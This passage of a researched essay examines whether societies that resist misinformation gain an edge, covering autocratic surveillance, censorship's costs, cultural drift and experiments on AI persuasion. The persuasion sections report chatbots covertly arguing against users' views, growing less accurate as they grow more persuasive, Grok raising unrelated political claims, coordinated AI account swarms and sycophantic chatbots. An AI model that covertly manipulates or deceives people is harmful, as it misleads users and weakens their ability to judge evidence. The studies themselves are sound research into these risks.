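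Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps police identify people they already suspect, which fits the economists' results. They are more doubtful about searching a whole population for unknown opponents. If a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will flag about 10,000 innocent people along with the ten, so only about one alert in a thousand will be right. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real threats. Better software reduces both kinds of error, but the trade-off remains, and people change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for.

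### What officials tell their rulers

The stronger version assumes that leaders can get accurate information when they want it. In an autocracy, much of that information comes from people whose careers depend on what it shows. Officials who are judged by a number have a reason to misreport it. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022) argues that AI could make this problem worse by feeding rulers' own illusions back to them. An AI system trained on false figures repeats the errors in a form that looks objective, and an autocracy has fewer critics than a democracy to point them out.

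According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials hide trouble when Beijing asks for stability and exaggerate threats when it asks for vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems add to the distortion by overstating how reliable those systems are. The Soviet government executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked the results, which gave anyone who ran a later census an obvious reason to report a larger population.

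The economist Luis Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly economic growth by about 35%, as the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates* explains. He compared official growth in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with satellite measurements of light at night, which rises with economic activity and is hard to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. With a 35% overstatement, true growth of 2% a year becomes 2.7% in the official figures, and an economy that really grew by 49% over twenty years would appear to have grown by 70%.

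Democracies also overstate growth, though Martínez's comparison suggests they do so less. Chan and co-authors, who also used night lights, found that overstating growth by about 1% came before a 0.5% rise in the share of people who intended to vote for the government. Leaders may not believe their own inflated figures, however. Li Keqiang, a former Chinese premier, reportedly admitted that the country's GDP figures were unreliable. Martínez's estimate is good evidence that autocracies publish misleading statistics, but it does not show how well informed their rulers are.

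*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese company had used to score political sensitivity. People who expect censorship avoid saying what they think, so the model had few examples of the language it was supposed to catch. Training it on more censored posts hardly helped, but training it on uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it considerably. Farrell concludes that autocracies depend on freer societies more than they admit.

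One reader of Farrell's post objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good data about public opinion, relying on local reports, informants and a loyal elite. This is a fair reply to the view that bad information will bring the regime down. But the claim that bad information puts a state at a competitive disadvantage requires only that misinformed rulers make more damaging mistakes than well-informed ones, even if they stay in power.

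China's zero-Covid policy is a plausible example. Local officials rigidly enforced lockdowns for nearly three years. In November 2022, protesters in many cities held up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government abandoned most of the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", a cycle of tight control and sudden loosening. In their view, surveillance was good at identifying individuals but could not contain anger that so many people shared. Economic strain also pushed the government to change course, so poor information only partly explains the reversal.

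*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a working paper from the Becker Friedman Institute, offers a theory of how such mistakes could get worse over time. In its mathematical model, repression makes a dictator safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, gets worse advice, and makes more mistakes. The paper does not test the model against data, but the model explains how a calculating ruler could end up in an information bubble without choosing one.

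Shulman thinks AI could lead a regime's next generation of leaders to believe its official line. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he recalls that Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible. A party that wanted to prevent another Gorbachev might score officials for loyalty and use AI to raise their scores. The people who did best would be those who really believed the official line, so the eventual successors could be "driven mad" by a system their predecessors built to control others. He imagines something similar in Iran if clerics found that some AI advisers weakened faith and others strengthened it, and chose the second kind for everyone, including themselves.

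His main remedy is to study how this happens and explain it to the regimes concerned, since few rulers want to deceive themselves. Leaders who understood the danger could keep an honest system for their own use. But they would have to accept answers that contradicted the party, and any subordinate who maintained the system would have the same reasons as everyone else to make those answers agreeable.

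### What blocking Google cost China

Filters can also cut off information that has nothing to do with politics. Google moved its search engine out of mainland China in 2010, after a public confrontation with the government, and China blocked its services completely in June 2014. In *Shadow of the Great Firewall* (2020), Zheng and Wang compared inventors in China before and after the block with similar inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, using the patents they filed in the United States. After the block, the Chinese inventors drew on a narrower range of knowledge, closer to what they already knew, and their inventions were worth less. Scientific papers and patents were still available online, but the inventors had lost an easy way to find work outside their own fields.

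Other researchers found similar damage elsewhere. Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, estimate that after Google's withdrawal economists in China published about 28% less than those in neighbouring regions and their citations fell by about 30%, with the strongest scholars losing the most. Kong, Lin and colleagues, in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, found a large and lasting fall in the quantity and quality of innovation at firms that relied on foreign knowledge. The fall was larger in regions with their own web filters.

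Companies also took advantage of having less informed investors. In *Panda Games*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2020) found that after Google left, firms with foreign operations published rosier annual reports than purely domestic firms did, and their share prices were less informative. Insiders could then sell more of their own shares at higher prices. The government had targeted political information, but it also made the stock market worse at distinguishing good companies from bad ones.

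These are some of the clearest measurements of the losses from censorship, though they cover particular groups of people rather than the whole economy. China became one of the world's leading producers of commercial AI during the same period, so the losses did not stop it from competing. There is a separate, large literature on whether autocracies grow more slowly overall.

AI may also ease the trade-off for the censor. Blocking Google cut off information about chemistry as well as politics, whereas a licensed Chinese model can answer questions about chemistry and refuse those about protests. Pan and Xu's finding that the gap between Chinese and foreign models shrinks on less sensitive questions suggests that developers can already separate the two, at least roughly. Economists would gain less than chemists, because some of the information economists need, such as how fast the economy is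 really growing, is what an autocracy has most reason to control.

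## The case that competition between societies no longer rewards good judgement

The first two views disagree about which societies cope best with polluted information, but both assume that coping badly sets a society back. China lost research and inventions when it blocked Google, but it still became one of the world's leading producers of AI. Perhaps countries can now be wrong about a great deal without falling behind. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has a theory called cultural drift that would explain this.

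### Why cultures drift

Hanson thinks culture evolves by natural selection. People copy habits and rules from those around them, and groups whose habits work well grow or attract imitators, so the habits spread. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he calls this process humanity's superpower and argues that it has broken down. He compares it to driving. A driver who goes slowly, sees well and has responsive steering can correct small errors, but she will leave the road if enough of these conditions get worse. He thinks cultural evolution also depends on four conditions, and that all four have deteriorated since about 1700.

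| What keeps cultures on the road | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Many different cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, under one worldwide elite culture |
| Badly adapted cultures fail | War, famine and disease finished them off | Wealth, health and peace protect them |
| Circumstances change slowly | World population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in under twenty years |
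| Cultures change little of their own accord | People tried to live as their parents had | Activists change norms on purpose |

In 1700, most people lived in largely self-sufficient communities of about a thousand. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson says that a village with harmful marriage customs would not have lasted, because its people lived close to starvation and its neighbours would have absorbed it. Nation states then merged the villages, often by force, and gave them a common language and laws. More recently, ambitious people everywhere have come to resemble one another. Countries still differ in food, dress and holidays, but Hanson thinks these differences have little effect on which cultures last.

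In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he uses "drift" to mean change that comes neither from selection nor from a response that earlier selection built into people. Deliberate reform could make up for weak selection if it targeted whatever was failing, but he thinks the young people whose movements drive much of the change give little thought to what makes a society last. Some drift is random, and some returns people to tendencies that culture once held in check, such as laziness and living for the moment.

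Hanson's argument extends easily to misinformation, though that is not his subject. A country could come to tolerate officials who lie, or newspapers that never correct their mistakes, and nothing would force it to change back.

### Tools and norms

Hanson thinks selection still works well on anything that one person or firm can try without asking everyone else, which is why technology and business practices improve so fast. He thinks it no longer works well on norms that a whole group has to share. He compares these norms to the features that members of a species must have in common in order to breed. Members can differ in many other ways, but the shared features improve mainly when one species replaces another.

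Companies leave some practices to each employee and set others for everyone. An employee may be able to take notes however she likes, but she can't ignore the company's rules about which decisions need a written record. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson says that most innovation in industry comes from good companies replacing bad ones, and that attempts to rescue a decaying company culture usually fail. They fail even though managers have a lot of money at stake and can dismiss almost anyone. The leaders of a country have weaker incentives and less power. Some rules hardly vary even between countries. Hanson's example is payment for organs, which only Iran permits. Even if Iran's policy were a good one, it would spread only if it succeeded visibly enough to make other countries change their laws.

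Epistemic resilience includes both practices that help whoever adopts them and norms that do little good unless others share them. A bank that phones customers back before large transfers, or buys software that detects fake voices, loses less to fraud whatever other banks do, and its competitors can copy it. But one customer's trust in the central bank's statements does little good in a bank panic unless her neighbours share it. A newspaper that prints corrections may lose readers to one that never admits a mistake, unless readers expect corrections from every paper.

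Some tools also depend on norms. Forethought hopes for hard-to-fake records of a claim's origin, but these are of little use until many publishers attach them and many readers look for them. The coin testers in Athens were useful mainly because the law required every seller to accept their verdict.

Trust in public institutions, the standards of courts and the independence of statistical offices vary mostly from country to country. With a couple of hundred countries, there is far more variety than Hanson sees in elite culture, so a lack of alternatives is probably not the main obstacle to competition rewarding good judgement. His argument applies better to the penalty for doing badly on these things, which may be too small to make a country change.

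Hanson thinks competition once rewarded openness. He says liberal norms spread because the most successful societies were liberal and the others were afraid of being left behind. If innovation stopped, that reason would disappear, and he expects open inquiry, which he values more than anything else in today's culture, to decline with it. His interviewer, who writes the blog Nothing Human, is unconvinced, and suggests in *Considerations on Cultural Drift* that truth-seeking is useful enough for later societies to keep. They could both be partly right, because a society can keep the inquiry it finds useful and drop the rest, as China tries to do with its licensed AI models.

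### Why states stopped dying

The best evidence that the penalties for bad judgement have weakened comes from research on what political scientists call state death. Tanisha Fazal's book *State Death* notes that about half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist. In *State Death in the International System* (2004), she used statistics to estimate how circumstances affect how long states survive, and found that conquest and occupation almost stopped destroying states after 1945. She credits this change to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted and imposed on others.

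But her other results make it doubtful that conquest ever selected for good judgement. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were much more likely to die than others, because each rival feared that the other would take the land first. Poland's neighbours, for example, divided it among themselves in the eighteenth century. A state's power was only weakly related to its survival. A shrewd government between two hostile empires may well have been in more danger than a foolish one on a remote island. If so, the end of conquest removed a penalty that fell mostly on states in bad locations.

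Douglas Lemke reaches a similar conclusion about power in *How States Die* (2025), finding that neither strength nor victory in conflict was associated with longer survival. He counts many more states than earlier research did, including "territorial contenders", which control people and land without diplomatic recognition. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch gives Somaliland as an example in a short notice of the book.

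Lemke also questions Fazal's explanation. In a chapter called *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, he tests whether the norm kept states in the developing world alive, either directly or through trade, international organisations or help from the superpowers. He finds that only the unrecognised contenders became less likely to die after 1945, although the norm should protect recognised states. He concludes that the earlier finding does not hold once he leaves out the developed world. Many developing countries became independent only after 1945, so there may have been too few recognised states before then for a fair comparison. Still, his result suggests that the new safety of recognised states is largely limited to richer countries, which are also the ones most likely to lead in advanced AI.

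States still lose territory. Dan Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, used new data on attempted conquests and found that attempts to take part of a country remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied a large area. They now more often seize a small area, preferably one with few people and no garrison, and then try to avoid a war. Altman therefore thinks states are avoiding war rather than respecting borders, and that the decline of war changed conquest, not the reverse. His book *Taking Territory*, which the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College announced in May 2026, extends the argument.

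Whether a norm or a fear of war keeps states alive matters little for the competitive claim. A government that misreads a rival's intentions may lose an empty island, but the loss will rarely force it to rethink how it gathers information. Larger losses could return, however. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Fazal called the invasion the most threatening test of the norm since the Second World War. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) treats the attempt to take a whole country as an outlier but warns that other powers may be tempted if Russia keeps the land it took. Russia also illustrates how much error a state can survive. Its leaders expected a short war, and nearly five years later they are still in power.

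### Selection without death

A culture can disappear without its members dying. One reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out to Hanson that slavery went out of fashion without many deaths because ideas spread from mind to mind. The interviewer thinks that by 1870 other states had noticed that the British were winning and decided to copy them, even adopting their suits and football. Another reader mentioned migration, since millions of people risk their lives to reach rich countries and few go the other way. If good judgement makes a country rich or safe, copying and migration could spread it without conquest.

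Hanson accepts that people still copy the successful, but he worries that the signs of success have drifted, so people may copy what is prestigious rather than what works. Britain's imitators, for example, took up tea and lawns along with industry. Good judgement is also hard to see from outside. A foreign government can easily copy a factory or a tax, but it may not know that a rival avoided a bank run because its citizens trusted the statistics office.

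Firms and armies still face hard competition. Fraud, bad forecasts and false rumours cost companies money, and an army that believes false reports can lose a battle within hours. One of Hanson's readers, who follows shifts in public sentiment for a living, argued that people's beliefs are corrected by events faster than Hanson allows. In his experience, people who believe conspiracy theories tend to lose money in financial markets, and he expects measles outbreaks to weaken opposition to vaccines. These pressures are a good reason to expect tools and working practices to keep improving, but they are less reassuring about shared norms, because the people harmed by a mistake are often not those who spread it. Parents who refuse vaccines also put other people's children at risk, and when an investor loses her savings to a rumour, her loss does not restore trust in the financial regulator.

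Cultural variety may also be growing again. A reader argued that the worldwide elite culture peaked with American dominance and late twentieth-century mass media, and that China's rise and a divided internet are now reversing the trend. Hanson called this a good point, but replied that online communities can't differ much in important ways while their members live under the same laws. His reply is weaker for countries, which have their own laws. China's AI models, trained to different political limits, are part of this divided internet.

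### What fertility can show

Most of Hanson's evidence concerns falling birth rates. He also mentions mental illness, drug addiction, overcomplicated law and excessive spending on medicine and education, but he says drift is most plausible for fertility. None of these is a measure of how well a society tells true from false. People who have fewer children may fully understand the costs and benefits. Birth rates could drift while courts and newspapers stayed as accurate as ever.

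Hanson's forecast also depends on fertility. He expects world population to peak and shrink, the economy to follow, and innovation to gradually stop. The interviewer replies that Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson relies on, did not offer it as a forecast. The interviewer also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution and doubt that a smaller population would hurt innovation much, since research institutions now do work that once depended on large numbers of people exchanging ideas. Hanson thinks Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics.

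If Hanson is right about fertility, though, that is worse for the competitive claim than if nothing were selecting between societies. He calls differences in birth rates the main selection pressure left. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, have been doubling in number about every twenty years, and he thinks groups like them could dominate the world in a few centuries. He attributes their success partly to isolation. The Amish avoid cars, telephones and the internet to limit outsiders' influence. In his view neither group values open inquiry. Competition would then favour people who keep outside information away, much as the second view predicts for states, and skill at judging that information would count for little.

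Hanson offers this as a straightforward projection of current trends and does not claim it is very likely. Some readers expect the projection to fail within decades, because technology will change and because these groups depend on the larger society around them. He answers that both groups existed before their neighbours' technological lead, and lived less well then. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, makes a more basic objection. If better-adapted cultures eventually replace a badly adapted one, selection is working as it should. Hanson has described a very slow penalty, which a country could ignore for generations.

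### Whether AI would restore the pressure

Hanson thinks AI could speed up the selection of cultures, but only if AI systems were free to evolve cultures independently of human ones. He expects human-level AIs to take their values from the culture that made them, as children do. They would be cheap to copy, so their numbers would grow until their earnings barely covered the cost of running them, and wasteful habits could then be fatal. But if people required AIs to share human norms, AI culture would drift along with human culture.

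*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (2024), another of his posts, counts this as a neglected cost of AI safety efforts. His later post *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* is more hopeful, because he thinks people who don't want markets to run human life may let them run the lives of AIs. One reader replied that the obvious way for AI cultures to adapt would be to cut humans out. Even without that danger, selection among AIs would not necessarily improve what people believe. AI advisers depend on income from customers, and some customers, as Shulman fears, will pay for an adviser that protects the beliefs they already have.

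## How much AI-made content and AI persuasion change what people believe

An AI adviser that tells its customers what they want to hear can mislead them without anyone intending harm, but most fears about AI and belief concern deliberate deception. The first step in the argument that epistemic resilience gives societies a competitive advantage depends on whether those fears are justified. AI could make false or manipulative information more damaging by flooding people with fakes, arguing them out of accurate beliefs in conversation, or making them doubt real evidence.

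### More fakes for the same attention

Fakes are now cheap to make but still slow and expensive to check. Şimşek (2026), in *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI*, a background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, adds that online platforms reward whatever attracts attention, so a fake can earn money more easily than careful reporting.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that the volume of fakes matters much less than people fear, a case they first made in 2023 with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. They argue that people have limited attention, and those who want false stories could already find more than they had time to read. Reaching everyone else is as hard as it was before AI, and most people who see a political message barely change their minds.

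Skeptics of AI persuasion draw their best evidence from political advertising. Campaigns, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 US election cycle, but field experiments have repeatedly found tiny effects. In one, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. An analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact in general elections found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. If professional ads do so little, cheaper AI-made ads of the same kind should not do much more.

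Repetition makes a claim more believable in laboratory studies, so a flood of AI-made content might change beliefs by repeating the same claims. But Simon and Altay point out that the effect disappears when people distrust the source or think the information around them is poor. Repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

People change their beliefs quickly when sources they trust agree. For example, almost everyone accepted within hours that Queen Elizabeth II had died. A forgery that imitates a trusted source is therefore more dangerous than many anonymous ones. Şimşek describes forgeries of this kind, including fabricated news broadcasts, cloned voices of news anchors and counterfeit articles. Unintentional errors can also damage a trusted source's reputation. Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts after the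 BBC complained that they had attributed false stories to it.

A flood of AI-made content could also do harm even if nobody believed a fake. AI tools increasingly answer questions about the news, so fewer readers visit the newspapers that paid for the reporting. According to Şimşek, forecasts suggest that visits to publishers from search engines will fall by more than 40% within three years, and small publishers are likely to suffer most. A society that loses its reporters has fewer accurate claims to believe, however good its citizens are at spotting false ones. The advertising experiments do not measure this harm.

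### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The 2024 elections did not bring the disaster many people had predicted, but Linzer and Harper (2025) warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* against mistaking this for stability. The elections were a weak test in any case, because campaigns hardly used AI ads.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a much better test. Spending on AI-generated political ads had reached $80 million by early October (Franz and Ridout, 2026, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*). By 21 October it was $137 million, and more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The final estimate was $187 million, over 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026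 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party ran 90% of the ads.

Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most, won the Senate race in Texas for the Democrats, as Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) concluded that foreign interference did not seem to sway voters either, though experts told the Singaporean broadcaster that the real harm may have been deeper divisions and less trust.

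This fits the sceptics' prediction, but an election result cannot show what would have happened without the ads, and Republicans might have lost by more. The spending was a little over 1% of the cost of the 2024 cycle. An effect of one percentage point would decide a few close races but be undetectable in the national result. The midterms are therefore evidence against a dramatic effect but not much evidence for or against a small one.

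The sceptics' evidence comes from testing AI on voters, whose minds are especially hard to change because most have long-standing loyalties and months to hear the other side. That evidence is less reassuring about a bank panic, when customers may have no firm opinion of the bank and only an hour to decide.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Unlike an ad, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads.

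*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*) is the largest study of why chatbots persuade. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

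Hackenburg and colleagues compared several possible sources of this persuasive power:

- Size: a tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 points.
- Later training: two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size were 3.5 points apart.
- Personal information: telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.
- Instructions: a model told to rely on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told simply to be as persuasive as it could.

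The midterms produced data that will help campaigns aim future ads at very specific audiences, according to *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026). But using personal information has only a small benefit, so better targeting may not make those ads much more persuasive.

The results on training are more worrying. The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched one of the GPT-4o versions. A group could therefore make a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's permission.

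The chatbots persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the claims became less accurate as the chatbots became more persuasive. Of the 466,769 claims checked, 81% were rated accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A chatbot combining the most persuasive features was estimated to move opinion by 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate.

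The falsehoods themselves did not seem to persuade people. When told to make up information, one model became less accurate but no more persuasive. A chatbot that makes dozens of claims in a few minutes seems to get more of them wrong, and listeners do not penalise it for the errors. Honest persuasion is therefore still possible, including by chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories.

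### AI against debating champions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000.

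| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | about 13 points |

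Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching and spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said at each point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under limits similar to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was only as persuasive as they were. A voice assistant that speaks at a human pace might therefore lose much of the advantage, although these experiments used only text. Even then, an AI could match a trained debater in any number of conversations at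 once, which would be very useful to a propagandist.

In the last experiment, the canvassers came from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about politics, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the experiment on giving, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

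The most troubling result for epistemic resilience is that people seemed largely unable to tell when the chatbot they were talking to was wrong. The share of its claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought it had lied or made things up. People are good at telling true headlines from false ones when a researcher asks them to judge accuracy, but that skill did not seem to protect them from a chatbot making dozens of claims in 14 minutes. Protection would have to come from the companies that build chatbots and from people who check on them.

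### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. This was easy to notice, but a company that wanted to influence its users would presumably be less obvious about it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service to test this. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the service for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

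- One group kept using the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks.
- Another used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation.
- The last group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

The researchers turned answers about a $1,500 monthly payment into a hypothetical yes-or-no vote. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved that vote by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, covert persuasion had a detectable effect, but only about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

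This does not conflict with the contests against debaters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a persuasive message from accepting it. The contests measured only acceptance, because they paid people to sit through the message. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot first had to find an opening. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had chosen it for its links to jobs and money and had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

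The rarity of covert messages explains only part of the tenfold gap. Covert persuasion raised the share of people who got at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points, so dividing the effect by that increase roughly doubles it. The remaining gap of about fivefold has to come from weaker messages and fading. A covert mention contained about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and many of the mentions came days or weeks before the survey. Among people who had an opening in the last day before the survey, the estimated effect of getting the message was about two-fifths of the open conversation's, though this comparison is less reliable because late openings were not randomly assigned.

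Velez and colleagues found no sign that more mentions added up to a larger effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their views did not change any more. Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to think it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

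A determined company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully or train it specifically to persuade, and the researchers deliberately did neither. They think either step would be easier to catch, because outsiders can repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and notice when its answers change. This safeguard exists only where independent people are free to run such tests and publish the results, so some societies could end up better protected than others.

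Chatbots can also change opinions about candidates. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which a conversation of about six minutes moved American voters by nearly four points out of 100. When the team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points, according to a news article on Brewminate. Researchers arranged these conversations, and people rarely start them on their own. Anthropic found that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026.

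### When real evidence looks fake

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, people online claimed that photos of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were AI fakes because the crowd did not appear in the reflection on the side of her plane. The Atlantic Council (2024) explains that the plane was angled away from the crowd. Thousands of people were there, and journalists took their own pictures.

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that dishonest people get from doubt about what is real. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. This denial is unconvincing if only 2% of embarrassing recordings are fake. But if 40% are, a careful voter who knows nothing else about a recording should be only 60% sure that it is genuine, and the guilty politician benefits from her doubt.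 Better judgement alone would not help her, because her doubt is reasonable.

The Harris photographs were easy to defend because so many people could vouch for them. A recording of a private meeting has no crowd of witnesses, so defending it takes other evidence. Trusted reporters, courts and forensic laboratories can often settle such a dispute, but a country without them is left with competing claims. For this kind of harm, differences between societies probably depend more on institutions than on how well people judge images.

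In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians kept more support if they falsely claimed that a written report of a scandal was misinformation. The claim did little against video. But the experiments took place before AI tools could produce convincing video on demand, so such claims may now be more effective against video.

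Persuasive chatbots can also leave people less sure of their opinions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views, for up to 21 days, and never raised it. Some of that doubt may be healthy. But if the same holds for well-founded beliefs, confusing people would be easier than convincing them, and confusion would be enough for a foreign government that wants a rival's public to trust nothing.

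### Swarms and slower damage

A chatbot has few chances to persuade users if it waits for them to raise politics, but it can create more by joining their discussions. In a 2026 article in Science, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned about large groups of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, coordinate with one another and adjust to how people respond. Such accounts could join online communities and create the impression that most members hold a certain view, which may matter even to people who would ignore an ad.

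This is a forecast of what the technology makes possible, not a measurement of how many minds such swarms have changed. The swarms would also face the problem of attention that sceptics raise, though less severely, because they would enter communities that people already follow. In a bank panic, they might not need to change anyone's opinion of the bank, because fifty apparent neighbours saying they are withdrawing their money could be enough to start a queue.

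Yang and colleagues also survey damage that nobody intends, such as the harm from chatbots that agree too readily with their users. They think feedback loops might eventually split people into separate groups, and they expect persuasion, offloading and feedback loops to reinforce one another. For example, someone who has stopped checking facts for herself should be easier to persuade. Experiments that last a few weeks and test one mechanism at a time would miss most of this, so the small effects they find are weak evidence against slow damage, though they aren't evidence for it either. Yang and colleagues also conclude that AI could improve people's reasoning if developers and institutions worked towards that.

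### How large the harm is

Today, AI probably moves a country's opinion on a typical political question by about one percentage point at most, and much of that seems to fade within months. That shift is enough to decide a close election but far too small to explain why one society would fall behind another. The estimate covers only political opinion. Fraud, panic and the loss of reliable reporting could do more harm, but no comparable experiments have measured them.

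The harm could grow if persuasive conversations became common. Campaigns and covert influence operations already reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Suppose a campaign writes to ten million people and 2% of them have a full conversation. If each conversation worked as well as the open one about basic income, the campaign would gain about 42,000 supporters for a policy. If the effect faded as it did in the contests with debaters, about 6,000 would remain after several months. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the main questions for future research.

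If past trends hold, making AI more persuasive would change beliefs less than having more conversations with it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only about three points to a model's persuasive effect, though their estimate comes from models of early 2025 and may not hold for much more capable ones. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in Philosophy & Technology, considers AI that argues far better than any human but is not reliably truthful. If such arguments were everywhere, a convincing argument would no longer be a good reason to believe its conclusion, because there could be an equally convincing argument for a false one. People would have to decide what to believe mostly by who was making the argument, which would make trustworthy sources more valuable and careful reasoning by individuals less so.

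## What media literacy teaching achieves

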